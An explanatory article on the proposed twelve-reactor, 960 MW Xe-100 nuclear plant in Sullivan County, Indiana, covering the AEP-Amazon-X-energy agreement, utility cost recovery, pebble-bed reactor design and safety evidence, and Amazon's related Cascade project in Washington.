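# The plan by AEP, Amazon and X-energy for a 960-megawatt nuclear plant in Indiana

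## The agreement in brief and the companies behind it

The Sullivan County project is a proposed nuclear power plant of twelve small reactors, totaling 960 megawatts (MW), at or near the site of a retired coal plant in western Indiana. On 19 October 2026, the utility American Electric Power (AEP) and the reactor developer X-energy announced a joint development agreement, under which they will study and prepare the plant together but neither is obliged to build it. Amazon is helping to fund that work. If the plant goes ahead, Amazon would also buy its electricity under a long-term contract "covering the costs of the facility and its operations", according to World Nuclear News' *AEP, Amazon and X-energy planning 12-SMR plant* (2026). Nobody has decided to build the plant, and ten days after the announcement Niño (2026), in *Amazon will fund the development of 12 small nuclear reactors*, had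 no cost or construction start date to report.

### The companies

AEP is a holding company in Columbus, Ohio, whose subsidiaries run regulated utilities in several states. It owns the land in Sullivan County, the site of its former coal-fired Breed Generating Station. One subsidiary, Indiana Michigan Power, serves parts of both states and ran Breed. AEP signed the agreement through this subsidiary, according to Enerdata's *X-energy, AEP and Amazon explore 960 MW SMR project in Indiana* (2026). Indiana Michigan Power also runs AEP's one existing nuclear plant, Donald C. Cook in Michigan, so it would be the natural owner and operator of a second. Nexithon Technologies' *X-energy's 960 MW Indiana Bet Is a Nuclear Option* (2026) says the utility would own and operate the new plant, but that is a company blog, and X-energy (2026) named no owner in its release.

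Amazon is involved as an owner of data centers, which house the computers behind its cloud business, Amazon Web Services. In 2024 it paid the power producer Talen Energy $650 million for a 960 MW data-center campus in Pennsylvania, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Amazon buys nuclear-powered data center from Talen*. Amazon Web Services also joined a settlement with AEP's Indiana subsidiary, Indiana Michigan Power, on the terms for large-load customers, meaning those whose demand is big enough to require new plants or power lines, according to the utility's *IM and Stakeholders File Large Load Settlement to Advance Grid Reliability* (2024). Amazon holds a stake in X-energy as well, so it stands to gain as both an investor and a buyer if the reactors sell.

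X-energy, a Maryland company that listed on the Nasdaq in April 2026, would supply the Xe-100, an 80 MW reactor cooled by helium. It is a small modular reactor, a class of units of up to about 300 MW that designers intend to build repeatedly from factory-made parts. No Xe-100 has run yet. The first four, planned for a Dow chemical site in Texas, were still awaiting a construction permit from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when the Indiana announcement came out.

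### What 960 megawatts amounts to

A plant's capacity, in megawatts, is the rate at which it can produce electricity. Its output over a period comes in megawatt-hours (MWh), and one megawatt kept up for one hour makes one MWh. People mix the two up constantly, and the difference matters here because capacity drives most of what a nuclear plant costs, while a buyer of power usually pays for the energy. For the Sullivan County project the sums run as follows:

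- 12 reactors × 80 MW = 960 MW
- 960 MW × 8,760 hours in a year = 8,409,600 MWh, if every reactor ran flat out without a stop
- 8,409,600 MWh × 0.95 = about 8.0 million MWh a year

The 95% in the last line is a generous assumption about how much of the time the reactors would be available. American reactors now in service average a little over 90% of their maximum output, and their operators have had decades of practice with a familiar design. At 90%, the plant would make about 7.6 million MWh a year. At 80%, which would not be unusual in the early years of a new type of reactor, it would make about 6.7 million.

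The plant has the same 960 MW rating as the Pennsylvania data center campus. Running at its full rating all year, the campus would use 8.4 million MWh, slightly more than the plant could make. Real campuses run below their rating, and at three-quarters of it this one would use 6.3 million MWh. The twelve-reactor plant would therefore produce about as much electricity as one very large campus uses. The newest proposals are far bigger, and a single data center that SB Energy is developing in Ohio accounts for 10.4 gigawatts (10,400 MW) of AEP's contracted demand, according to *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026). At full load, that site would need the output of eleven Sullivan County plants. For Indiana Michigan Power, however, 960 MW is a lot, about a third of its present peak demand in Indiana.

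Yearly totals don't show when the power arrives, which matters a good deal for artificial intelligence. Training a large model can keep thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks, and the chips are so expensive that leaving them idle loses money. Demand for power from AI therefore drops much less overnight than a town's does. Solar panels cannot match that pattern without a great deal of storage. Amazon said in a statement that it is backing the Xe-100 because it can "run around the clock" (quoted in D'Attaray, 2026, *Amazon Funds Nuclear Project Planned to Generate Nearly 1 Gigawatt*). Reactors do stop for repairs, but with twelve of them, one stoppage would cut output by 80 MW, from 960 to 880. The plant would feed the public grid, so other plants could fill the gap.

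### Who normally pays for a power plant

A manufacturer that overspends on a factory cannot simply send its customers the bill. A regulated utility can, up to a point. Indiana Michigan Power has a monopoly over its territory in Indiana, and in exchange the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (IURC) sets what it may charge. The commission works out how much revenue the utility needs in a year and spreads that over the bills of its customers, the ratepayers. In outline:

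*Yearly revenue = running costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed rate of return)*

The rate base is the money the utility has invested in plants and lines and not yet recovered. The utility recovers a portion of that money each year through depreciation, and the last term pays investors while their money is tied up.

If a plant costs $1 billion and has a 40-year accounting life and an allowed return of 7%, ratepayers owe $25 million of depreciation and $70 million of return in the first year, or $95 million in total, plus fuel, staff and taxes. (These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates of the price of an Xe-100.) The return shrinks as the rate base shrinks, but over 40 years it totals about $1.4 billion, on top of the original $1 billion. If the plant instead costs $2 billion and the commission accepts the whole sum, all these dollar amounts double.

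The commission does not have to accept it. Regulators can refuse to put a cost on customers' bills if they find that the utility spent the money unwisely, and shareholders then take the loss. The 2026 profit forecast in AEP's third-quarter results (AEP, 2026) includes a partial disallowance on its Pirkey coal plant worth 6 cents a share, or a little over $30 million. That is a small amount for a company of this size. Utilities make their money from a growing rate base, and AEP expects its own to reach $162 billion by 2031, rising more than 13% a year. This gives a utility a constant reason to build, while its customers carry much of the risk if it builds badly or for demand that never appears.

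Data centers increase that last risk because a utility might build a plant mainly for one customer, and that customer might leave after ten years, with thirty years of depreciation still to go. Other customers would then have to pay the rest. AEP usually protects against this with take-or-pay contracts, which require a large customer to pay for an agreed amount of power whether or not it uses it. AEP estimates that the contracts it has signed will relieve existing residential customers of up to $21 billion in fixed costs over the life of the contracts.

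### What a power purchase agreement changes

A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy a plant's electricity on set terms. Sellers value it mainly for the predictable income, which makes borrowing easier. Amazon's contract for power from Talen's Pennsylvania nuclear plant runs until 2042, and Talen described it as a "long-term, steady source of revenue" in World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*. In September 2026 Amazon signed another agreement, for 690 MW over 20 years from the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, according to The Vanguard USA's *AEP, Amazon, X-energy study 960 MW nuclear plant in Indiana*.

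Both of those contracts involve existing plants. For a plant that has yet to be built, who bears the risk of overruns and outages depends largely on how the contract sets the price. If the buyer agrees to a fixed price per MWh, the owner bears any construction overrun and loses income whenever the reactors are shut down. If the buyer agrees to cover the plant's costs, whatever they turn out to be, the buyer bears the overrun. Lower output also raises the cost of each MWh. Every $80 million of yearly cost comes to $10 per MWh if the plant produces 8.0 million MWh a year, and about $12 if it produces only 6.7 million. The owner absorbs that difference under a fixed price, and the buyer does under a cost-covering contract.

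As the companies describe it, the Sullivan County contract sounds much more like the cost-covering kind. Josh Weissman, the Amazon vice president in charge of data-center capacity, said the company would "pay our full costs without passing them to others". If the signed terms match that, Amazon would bear the costs that ratepayers usually bear. But the companies have not published the terms, and even their outline has two clear gaps.

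One is how long the promise lasts. It holds "for the duration of the contract", but AEP's chief executive, Bill Fehrman, talks of a plant that runs for over half a century. A 20-year contract on the $1 billion plant above would end with $500 million still to recover, unless the price had been high enough to pay the plant off early. The other is the cost of the grid around the plant. In 2024 AEP and another utility, Exelon, objected to Amazon's plan to draw power for a data center directly from Talen's nuclear plant next door, arguing that it would shift up to $140 million in transmission costs to ratepayers, Utility Dive reported. A grid-connected plant avoids that dispute, but somebody still has to pay for any new lines it needs.

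A power purchase agreement normally provides no money until the plant produces power, so it doesn't fund the years of site studies and license applications that come first. X-energy's chief executive, J. Clay Sell, said in October 2024 that many companies had offered to buy clean power, but Amazon was the first to offer capital to build the plants, S&P Global reported. In Indiana, Amazon's development money covers the first part of the costs that arise before the plant runs.

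### From study to operation

Nuclear projects usually pass through five steps, each much more expensive than the one before, at least until the plant starts earning.

The Sullivan County project is at its first stage, the feasibility study. Engineers are examining the ground, the water supply and the grid connection, and preparing a cost estimate that could support a contract. Amazon pays in instalments as the work meets agreed milestones. In the risk list attached to its release, X-energy warned investors that the results might not support going ahead, that the companies might never sign the further agreements they need, and that the joint development agreement or Amazon's funding might end.

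A company needs a construction permit from the NRC to build a reactor and a separate operating license to run it. It can also apply for an early site permit, through which the NRC approves a site in advance. In January 2025, AEP was seeking federal grants to begin that process at two other sites, its Rockport plant in southern Indiana and a property called Joshua Falls in Virginia (AEP, 2025). The IURC separately decides whether an Indiana utility may build a plant and what it may charge for it.

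Then the owner makes the final investment decision, which formally commits the money to build. Most owners wait for the main permits first, because a regulator can require design changes that alter the price. An owner that cancels before the decision loses what it spent on studies and licensing, but cancelling afterwards can cost billions. Construction comes next, followed by operation. The companies estimate that this plant would create about 1,000 construction jobs and about 100 permanent ones.

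In practice the steps overlap, and a developer in a hurry may order slow-to-make parts before it has a permit. An Italian article, *Amazon finanzia una centrale nucleare da 960 MW in Indiana* (2026), reports that the companies expect to decide by the end of 2029 whether to go ahead with the project. That date is plausible, but no other report repeats it, and according to The Vanguard USA the companies gave no details on timing.

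## How the Xe-100 works and what earlier pebble-bed reactors showed

The Xe-100 is a pebble-bed reactor. Its core is a deep pile of graphite balls containing uranium, and helium flowing between the balls carries off the heat. German engineers started the first such reactor in the 1960s, and only three more have run since, one in Germany and two in China. Their record is mixed, and X-energy and its critics can both cite it.

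### From uranium to electricity

The Xe-100 uses TRISO (tristructural isotropic) fuel, which is made of grains about the size of poppy seeds. Each grain has a kernel of uranium oxycarbide 0.425 mm across, under four coatings. The first is porous carbon, which gives fission gases somewhere to collect, followed by dense carbon, silicon carbide and more dense carbon. When a uranium atom splits and releases heat, most of the radioactive fragments stay in the kernel or behind the coatings, which act together as a tiny pressure vessel. The fuel uses high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which few plants can supply. It contains 15.5% uranium-235, while the uranium in most power reactors contains less than 5%.

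Each pebble is a graphite sphere 6 cm across that contains about 19,000 grains. One core holds about 224,000 pebbles, according to X-energy's *Reactor Core Design Methods and Analysis* (2024), which the company wrote for the NRC. That makes roughly 4.3 billion grains per reactor. The graphite slows the neutrons that fission releases, which makes them much more likely to split other uranium atoms.

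Pebbles enter at the top and sink through a core 9.2 meters tall and about 2.4 meters wide. At the bottom, instruments check each one for damage and measure how much of its uranium has been used. Most pebbles then return to the top, and a pebble typically makes six trips. At the burnup X-energy plans, one reactor running at full power would discharge about 175 pebbles a day and move about 1,050 through the core. These figures assume 7 grams of uranium per pebble, an estimate from the size and number of the kernels. The reactor refuels while running at full power, whereas a water-cooled reactor stops every 18 to 24 months to refuel. The core therefore never has to hold many months' worth of spare fuel, so the control rods have less excess reactivity to hold down.

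The helium enters at 260°C and leaves at 750°C, under a pressure of 6 megapascals, or about 60 atmospheres. A kilogram of helium takes up about 5.19 kilojoules for each degree it warms, which fixes the flow:

*200,000 kW ÷ (5.19 × 490°C) = about 79 kg per second*

In slides from 2020, X-energy gave a helium flow of 71.1 kg per second, assuming that nearly a tenth of the gas bypasses the pebbles. The hot helium then flows over sealed metal tubes in a steam generator and boils the water inside them. The steam, at 565°C and 16.5 megapascals, drives a turbine, and the cooled helium returns to the reactor.

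Each unit turns 200 MW of heat into 80 MW of electricity, an efficiency of 40%. Water-cooled plants convert about a third of their heat, mainly because their coolant leaves the core at a lower temperature, which X-energy's *High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactors* puts at about 300°C.

*Design Requirements and Special Treatments Development Process for Xe-100* (Liao, 2026) describes the planned Dow plant in Texas, where four reactors will share a building and feed two turbines through a common steam pipe. If the Indiana plant repeats that layout three times, shutting down one reactor would still cut output by 80 MW, but shutting down one turbine could cut it by 160 MW.

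### Why the core should survive without pumps

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the fission fragments continue to decay. In a 200 MW core, this decay heat is about 13 MW in the first moments and still roughly 1 MW after a day. At Fukushima in 2011, the chain reaction had already stopped when the tsunami knocked out power to the cooling systems, and decay heat melted three cores. X-energy argues that the Xe-100 can shed its decay heat without pumps, power or operators.

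The chain reaction has to stop first, and rising heat mostly stops it. As the fuel warms, its uranium-238, which rarely splits, captures neutrons over a wider range of energies, leaving fewer to sustain the reaction. Warmer graphite has a similar overall effect. Japanese engineers tested this in March 2024 on the HTTR, a 30 MW helium-cooled reactor that uses fuel blocks instead of pebbles. They stopped all its gas circulators at full power, and the reactor's output fell to about zero without the shutdown system being used, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA).

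The effect lags slightly because the core must warm up before it responds, so the Xe-100 uses control rods to keep the steam temperature steady. The effect also reverses as the core cools, and fission can then start again. A second set of rods keeps the reactor shut down by dropping into the core under gravity when their drives lose power.

The decay heat must then pass from pebble to pebble, through 90 cm of graphite around the core, into the steel vessel and across to cooling panels in the surrounding cavity. Each reactor has its own panels, but in the Texas design all four reactors share a powered system that normally carries heat away from the panels. The safety case therefore depends on the panels removing enough heat without that system.

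This slow route is enough only because the core makes little heat for its size. X-energy gives a power density of 4.81 MW per cubic meter, compared with around 100 in a large pressurized-water reactor. The pebbles also contain about 45 tonnes of graphite, which takes a long time to heat up, and the narrow core keeps every pebble fairly near the edge. The drawback is that the reactor is bulky for its output. An Xe-100 vessel is 16.4 meters high, taller than that of a Westinghouse AP1000, which produces about 1,100 MW of electricity. The Sullivan County project would need twelve Xe-100s to produce 960 MW.

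### How hot the fuel can get

X-energy says on its website, in *The Foundation of Energy Reliability*, that its fuel is "physically incapable of melting under any scenario". That may be true, but TRISO coatings begin to let radioactive material through well before anything melts, so a better test is to measure how much escapes, at what temperature and after how long.

The best evidence comes from the US Department of Energy's Advanced Gas Reactor (AGR) program. Researchers pressed coated grains into small cylinders called compacts and irradiated them in the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. Laboratories in Idaho and Tennessee then heated some of the used compacts in furnaces, passed helium over them and measured what came out, including caesium, strontium, silver and krypton. *AGR-1 Post Irradiation Examination Final Report* (Demkowicz, Hunn and colleagues, 2015) describes the first batch.

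*Performance of AGR-1 high-temperature reactor fuel during post-irradiation heating tests* covers tests of 14 compacts at 1,600 to 1,800°C. Researchers heated an early set of three for about 300 hours, and between 3% and 34% of the silver escaped almost at once. They thought this silver had already leaked out of the grains' inner layers during irradiation, according to *First high temperature safety tests of AGR-1 TRISO fuel*. Silver is mostly a hazard to maintenance workers, because it settles on cooler metal parts. World Nuclear News' *Triso fuel triumphs at extreme temperatures* reported that most fission products stayed inside the grains even at 1,800°C, more than 200°C above the temperatures the laboratories expected in an accident. A second batch also beat the historical requirements "with significant margin", according to Idaho National Laboratory's *AGR-2 TRISO Fuel Post-Irradiation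 Examination Final Report*.

These results are good, but the sample was small. The 14 compacts held about 58,000 grains, roughly as many as three Xe-100 pebbles. The compacts came from a government program, and X-energy still has to show that its factory can make fuel as good. If one grain in 100,000 were faulty, each core would contain about 43,000 faulty grains. The Xe-100 will use the type of grain from the program's final campaign, which has the same coatings around a different kernel. In *Preliminary Results from Post-Irradiation Heating Tests*, Stempien, Cai and colleagues (2025) report heating four compacts of that fuel at 1,600°C for 300 hours.

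Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks the temperatures in an accident could be much higher. He was the expert witness for San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, a local group that opposed the Texas plant. He argued that if the helium escaped and circulation stopped, the core would approach 2,000°C and stay above 1,800°C for some time. Grain failures rise steadily above 1,600°C, and at 1,800°C they can be at least ten times as common.

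So the two sides differ by some 400°C on how hot the core would get, and furnace tests can't settle that because it depends on calculations about the core. The NRC Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Ruling on Intervention Petition)* (2026) did not settle it either. The board rejected the challenge because Waterkeeper had not tied it closely enough to the application, and because Dow's subsidiary, Long Mott Energy, had by then added a schedule for testing the fuel before construction ends. Waterkeeper asked the NRC's commissioners to review the decision, and in August Long Mott Energy (2026) urged them to refuse. The NRC has since issued the Texas construction permit.

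### An emergency zone of 400 meters

If the fuel keeps its radioactive material contained, an accident should do little harm beyond the plant site. X-energy therefore wants an emergency planning zone of about 400 meters. Large water-cooled reactors must have a 10-mile zone, where local authorities prepare to shelter or evacuate people from a radioactive cloud, and a 50-mile zone for protecting food and water.

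An emergency planning zone with a 10-mile radius covers about 314 square miles. A zone with a 400-meter radius covers less than a fifth of a square mile, about 1,600 times less. The Breed site lies on the Wabash River, which forms the state line here, so a 10-mile zone would include parts of Illinois and require plans from two states. A 400-meter zone could fit on the plant's own land. The county would not have to run evacuation drills for people outside it, and a reactor could be built much closer to a town or a factory.

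The NRC's staff set some precedent in late 2025 when it gave preliminary approval to a quarter-mile (about 400-meter) zone for TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. The Texas applicant wants similar treatment, and also argued that the old distances shouldn't decide who can challenge its permit. The licensing board rejected that argument, writing that it would take "significant bootstrapping" to rely on safety claims the NRC had not yet accepted.

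The board noted that the four Texas reactors would produce 800 MW of heat, about half as much as the country's smallest commercial reactor, which is rated at 1,677 MW. Indiana's twelve would produce 2,400 MW. An accident in one reactor would still involve only the radioactive material in its small core, but a flood, fire or earthquake could affect several reactors at once, particularly where four share a building. AEP could defend a 400-meter zone much more easily if it can show that no such event would affect several reactors.

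### What the earlier plants showed

| Plant | Fuel | Electrical output | Period of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVR, Germany | Pebbles | 15 MW | 1967–1988 |
| Fort St. Vrain, Colorado | Blocks | 330 MW | 1976–1989 |
| THTR-300, Germany | Pebbles | 300 MW | 1985–1988 |
| PBMR, South Africa | Pebbles | 165 MW planned | Never built |
| HTR-PM, China | Pebbles | 200 MW | Since 2021 |

The AVR, a small experimental reactor at Jülich, provides both the best evidence for pebble-bed reactors and the most troubling evidence against them. It ran for 21 years and was available about two-thirds of the time. In 1978 a steam generator leak let more than 25 tonnes of water into the reactor. In 1986 its operators sent through test pebbles containing wires that melted at known temperatures, and some showed that parts of the core were at least 200°C hotter than calculated. Radioactive caesium and strontium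 contaminated the vessel so badly that workers filled it with concrete before moving it in 2015. The contamination is a poor guide to the Xe-100, because the AVR ran its helium as hot as 950°C and much of its early fuel was worse than modern TRISO, but the hot spots are harder to dismiss because nobody had predicted them.

THTR-300, the attempt to scale up, ran for the equivalent of only 423 days at full power between 1985 and 1988. Its control rods pushed straight down into the pebbles and broke thousands of them. In May 1986 a fault in the fuel-loading system released radioactive dust, days after the Chernobyl disaster, when Germans were already alarmed about radiation. The reactor closed after its owners and the government could not agree on who should pay its rising costs. X-energy has dealt with the rod problem by running the Xe-100's rods through channels in the graphite beside the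 pebbles.

Fort St. Vrain had no pebbles, but it was the first power plant with a core made entirely of TRISO fuel. The fuel worked well, but the machinery around it was unreliable, and water repeatedly leaked into the helium from the bearings of the gas circulators. Over its life the plant produced only about 15% of the electricity it could have made at full power. This may be the most useful precedent for a buyer like Amazon, because it shows that excellent fuel doesn't guarantee a reliable supply of electricity.

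South Africa's utility, Eskom, began work on the Pebble Bed Modular Reactor (PBMR) in the 1990s but never got one running. The government stopped funding the project in 2010, by which time it had cost about 9 billion rand and had no customer and no outside investor willing to continue. X-energy's engineers include veterans of the German and South African programs.

China's HTR-PM is the plant most similar to the Xe-100. It has two reactors, each rated at 250 MW of heat, and a shared turbine. Construction began in 2012, the plant first supplied the grid in 2021, and commercial operation started on 6 December 2023. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested each reactor at 200 MW of heat, the full power of an Xe-100. They cut the electricity supply, which stopped the helium blowers and feedwater pumps, according to GRS, Germany's reactor safety organization. The reactors shed their decay heat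 without active cooling, a first at commercial scale according to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*.

The Chinese core in those tests was more like the Xe-100s planned for Indiana than a comparison of power density suggests. It is wider, about 3 meters across and 11 tall, so it made only 2.6 MW per cubic meter, little more than half the Xe-100's figure. But in a tall cylinder that loses heat through its sides, the temperature difference between center and edge depends on the heat made per meter of height, which was 18 MW in the tests and is 22 MW in the Xe-100.

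A more important difference is that the Chinese reactors kept their helium during the tests. Pressurized helium keeps circulating by itself and spreads the heat, whereas the accident Lyman describes begins with the helium gone. The Chinese tests are therefore strong evidence about a power failure but much weaker evidence about a large leak. The AVR's operators simulated a loss of helium in 1988, but that reactor had less than a quarter of the Xe-100's power.

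They also cannot show how reliable the plant will be. X-energy's target is 95% over a 60-year life, and HTR-PM had been in commercial service for less than three years when the Indiana plan was announced. China was confident enough to approve a larger successor at Xuwei, in Jiangsu province, in 2024.

### Dust, leaks and containment

Pebbles make graphite dust as they rub against each other and the walls. The dust picks up radioactive metals, settles around the helium circuit and can blow out if a pipe breaks. The Xe-100's inspection system removes damaged pebbles on each pass, which should avoid a repeat of THTR-300's mass breakage, but ordinary wear will still produce dust.

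X-energy's design is meant to limit hot spots in two ways. Cone-shaped sections at the top and bottom of the core even out how fast the pebbles move, and the fuel is dilute enough to keep temperature differences inside each pebble small. The company calculates any remaining hot spots with a code called VSOP (Very Superior Old Programs), which it planned to check against HTR-10, a small Chinese pebble-bed reactor, and other experiments. When X-energy sent its report to the NRC in April 2024, it still had most of that checking to do. Given what happened at the AVR, this is probably the most important work for the company to complete.

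The steam is at 16.5 megapascals and the helium at only 6, so if a steam generator tube cracked, steam would flow into the helium and toward the core. There it would react with hot graphite to make hydrogen and carbon monoxide, and it could also speed up the chain reaction by slowing more neutrons. The sealed tubes are the first defense. Designers of gas-cooled reactors usually add moisture detectors, and valves that isolate and drain a leaking steam generator.

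Large amounts of air can enter the reactor only after the helium has escaped. Oxygen then corrodes the hot graphite, slowly if the opening is small. The silicon carbide coating resists this corrosion much better than graphite does, but the AGR furnace runs described above used helium, so they provide little evidence of how the fuel behaves in air or steam.

The Xe-100's most visible difference from an ordinary nuclear plant is its lack of a thick, leak-tight containment building. Beyond Nuclear objects in *X-Energy submits SMR permit to build in Texas* that the industry has redefined containment so that each pebble counts as a containment. X-energy gives a similar description in its *Xe-100 Technology Explainer*, presenting the fuel as its own containment vessel, which removes the need for extensive structures. On its page about the Texas project, *Long Mott Energy, LLC*, the NRC uses the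 term "functional containment" for the combination of the kernel, its coatings, the pebble's graphite and the helium circuit.

There is a decent argument for omitting a conventional containment building. Such a building has to withstand the pressure when a large amount of very hot water flashes into steam, and the Xe-100 has no water in its core. But its barriers are not independent in the way that a fuel rod and a concrete dome are. A manufacturing fault could weaken the coatings of millions of fuel grains at once, with no leak-tight shell behind them. NRC rules ask applicants to assume a major accident with substantial melting of the core, and the Texas project sought a partial exemption from this requirement. The licensing board never ruled on whether the exemption was wise, because Waterkeeper hadn't addressed the reasons for it. The NRC completed its own safety review before it granted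 the permit, according to Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit*.

### Spent pebbles

The graphite that protects the fuel also makes the waste bulky. At 95% availability and X-energy's planned burnup, twelve reactors would discharge about 5 tonnes of uranium a year, a quarter of the roughly 20 tonnes from a water-cooled plant with the same output. But the 5 tonnes would be spread through some 700,000 pebbles, which would fill about 130 cubic meters, around sixteen times the space taken up by the water-cooled plant's fuel assemblies (roughly 8 cubic meters). Over 60 years, the Indiana plant would discharge more than 40 million pebbles.

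X-energy plans to count the spent pebbles and store them in casks. Because the waste is so dilute, each cubic meter gives off less heat, which makes air-cooled storage easier, and the coatings that hold in fission products inside the reactor should also hold them in a cask. The extra volume mostly means more casks, more land and, if a site ever opens to take the pebbles, more shipments. The United States has no permanent repository for spent fuel from power plants, so the pebbles would probably stay in Sullivan County for a long time. Waterkeeper also raised the effects of such storage in the Texas case, and the board rejected that challenge along with the rest of the group's environmental case.

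### Cooling the steam

To condense the steam leaving the turbine back into water, the plant has to shed 120 MW of heat per reactor, or 1,440 MW in all. A water-cooled reactor plant of the same output would have to shed nearly 2,000 MW, because it converts less of its heat into electricity than the Xe-100 does.

Evaporating water in cooling towers is the most effective way to remove the plant's waste heat. If evaporation removed all of this heat, the plant would lose about 600 kg of water a second, or 50,000 tonnes a day. That is a small share of the Wabash's average flow, but low water in a hot summer could still limit how much the plant may take.

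Air-cooled condensers work like car radiators and use almost no water. Dow's Texas plant would have them, with no cooling towers or water intakes, Power Magazine reports. They take up more land, and their fans use electricity. They also work worst on hot afternoons, which lowers the turbine's output when demand for air conditioning peaks. A hybrid system cools mostly with air and adds water on the hottest days. AEP has less reason than Dow to give up water cooling altogether, because there is a river next to its site. The feasibility study of the water supply should show how much water the plant could count on.

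## Amazon and X-energy, October 2024 to September 2026

Amazon chose X-energy's Xe-100 reactor two years before the Indiana announcement. On 16 October 2024 it led a financing round of about $500 million for the company, alongside the hedge fund founder Ken Griffin, the investment firms Ares and NGP, and the University of Michigan. X-energy planned to spend the money on finishing the reactor's design and licensing, and on the first phase of a fuel factory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee (X-energy, 2024). The round grew to $700 million before it closed, and X-energy has closed another of the same size, according to Value the Markets' *X-Energy Raises $1B in Nasdaq IPO Debut*.

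X-energy disclosed in the prospectus for its 2026 stock offering that Amazon had already lent it $20 million in September 2024, at 12% interest. The loan converted into an ownership stake on 11 October, at about $6.50 a unit. Amazon also received a warrant, a right to acquire more of the company later, which turned out to be worth far more than the loan.

Big technology companies usually support new power plants just by promising to buy the electricity. Daniel Gross, then a director of Amazon's climate fund, told Latitude Media that for a decade such promises had been enough to get solar and wind farms built, because the buyers had good credit and the revenue was certain enough for developers to borrow the money. Revenue from an Xe-100 is far less certain, because nobody has built one. Amazon invested directly to improve the odds that somebody would finish the first ones.

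### More than 5,000 MW by 2039

The two companies also set a goal of bringing more than 5,000 MW of new Xe-100 plants into service in the United States by 2039. In reactors, that means:

*5,000 MW ÷ 80 MW = 62.5, so at least 63 reactors*

X-energy prefers to build in blocks of four, which rounds the number up to 64 reactors, or 5,120 MW. This matches the company's prospectus, which lists a possible 144 reactors for three customers, including 4 for Dow and 76 for the British energy company Centrica, leaving 64 for Amazon.

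Those 64 reactors are options, not orders. To deliver them all between 2031 and 2039, X-energy's suppliers would have to complete about seven a year, more than the total number of pebble-bed reactors that have run worldwide since the 1960s. The Sullivan County project and the plant that Amazon is backing in Washington state would account for 24 of the 64 if both reach full size.

### Cascade, the first Amazon-backed plant

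The Washington plant, which Amazon calls the Cascade Advanced Energy Facility, would stand near Richland, beside the only nuclear power plant in the Pacific Northwest. Energy Northwest, a joint agency of 29 public utilities, runs the existing plant and would own, build and operate the new one, according to Power Magazine's *Amazon Unveils 'Cascade'*.

Energy Northwest had wanted small reactors for years. A 2019 state law requires an electricity supply free of greenhouse gases by 2045. In 2020, X-energy chose a site near Richland for its federally funded demonstration plant. X-energy moved the demonstration to Dow's site in Texas in 2023, but that July it signed a new joint development agreement with Energy Northwest for up to twelve reactors.

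The agency still needed someone to pay for the early work. Greg Cullen, one of its vice presidents, said that "this first, bold step is difficult for utilities", especially those that sell electricity at cost, the American Public Power Association reported. Such a utility has no profits to cover the cost of a failed study, so its customers pay for it. Energy Northwest, then called the Washington Public Power Supply System, defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983 after abandoning two unfinished reactors.

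In October 2024 Amazon agreed to fund the first feasibility phase in return for the right to buy the electricity from the first four reactors, which total 320 MW. Energy Northwest can add eight more, for another 640 MW, and offer that power to Amazon and to utilities in the region. X-energy has since said that public utilities may buy up to half the output of the full plant, or 480 MW. If they bought all of that, Amazon could have the first 320 MW and 160 MW of the rest.

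The 2023 agreement allowed for up to twelve reactors, and the 2024 deal included that maximum as an option. In 2025, Amazon published drawings of all twelve reactors and described the larger plant as the plan. Latitude Media reported in October 2025 that the plan had tripled from 320 to 960 MW, a slight overstatement given the earlier option. X-energy's prospectus six months later still described four reactors as the initial deployment, with the "potential" to reach 960 MW.

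Latitude Media also reported that Amazon would finance the construction, but the other accounts support only the claim that Amazon is paying for early development. Energy Intelligence's *Newbuild* described a power purchase agreement, not yet final in October 2024, that was meant to help attract a government loan. X-energy expects talks with the US Department of Energy's lending office to be under way by the time construction starts. So two years after Amazon's investment, Cascade still appeared to need most of its money for construction.

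As for the schedule, X-energy gave these dates in April 2026:

- Energy Northwest applies to the NRC for a construction permit by the end of 2026.
- The NRC issues the permit in 2028, and site construction starts in the first half of that year.
- The plant begins commercial operation in the early 2030s.

The middle step looks tight, because an application filed in late December 2026 would give the NRC at most 18 months to review it if work is to start by June 2028. The Texas application was filed in March 2025 and was still pending 18 months later, at the end of September 2026. A second application for the same reactor should go faster, because the NRC has already reviewed much of the design. Amazon gave a looser schedule in October 2025, when it expected construction to start by the end of the decade and operation to begin in the 2030s.

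The project had a construction contractor by 2025, but its site-specific design was still at the conceptual stage in April 2026. In June, X-energy (2026) told investors that development was under way.

### What Indiana copies from Cascade

Like Cascade, the Sullivan County project has twelve reactors totaling 960 MW, with Amazon as both early funder and eventual buyer. Amazon expects Cascade to create more than 1,000 construction jobs and over 100 permanent ones, almost exactly the figures for Indiana. This suggests that the Indiana job estimates are based on a standard plant and depend little on conditions in Sullivan County.

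The Indiana plant may also look like the one in the Cascade drawings, which show three blocks, each with four reactors, its own turbine area and air-cooled condensers. Richland is on the Columbia River, which is much bigger than the Wabash, so a nearby river evidently doesn't rule out air cooling.

The biggest difference is that Energy Northwest, unlike AEP, has no shareholders and sells power at cost, so the customers of its member utilities would probably pay for any overrun that Amazon's contract did not cover. For AEP, an expensive plant could also increase its rate base and profit, though the IURC can refuse to let it charge customers for wasteful spending.

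The two plans also divide the electricity differently. In Washington, public utilities can claim up to half of it, while in Indiana the companies talk of Amazon paying the plant's full costs. Energy Northwest would build next to a reactor it already runs, where it has trained staff and decades of data about the ground. AEP would build at a former coal plant, and its existing reactors are in Michigan.

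### Korean factories and "up to $50 billion"

Sixty-four reactors need many heavy parts that few factories can make. In August 2025 Amazon and X-energy signed an agreement with Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which runs South Korea's reactors, and Doosan Enerbility, a South Korean company that makes reactor vessels and steam generators. The Korean companies agreed to support the 5,000 MW plan and to work with Amazon and X-energy on engineering, supply chains, construction planning and investment.

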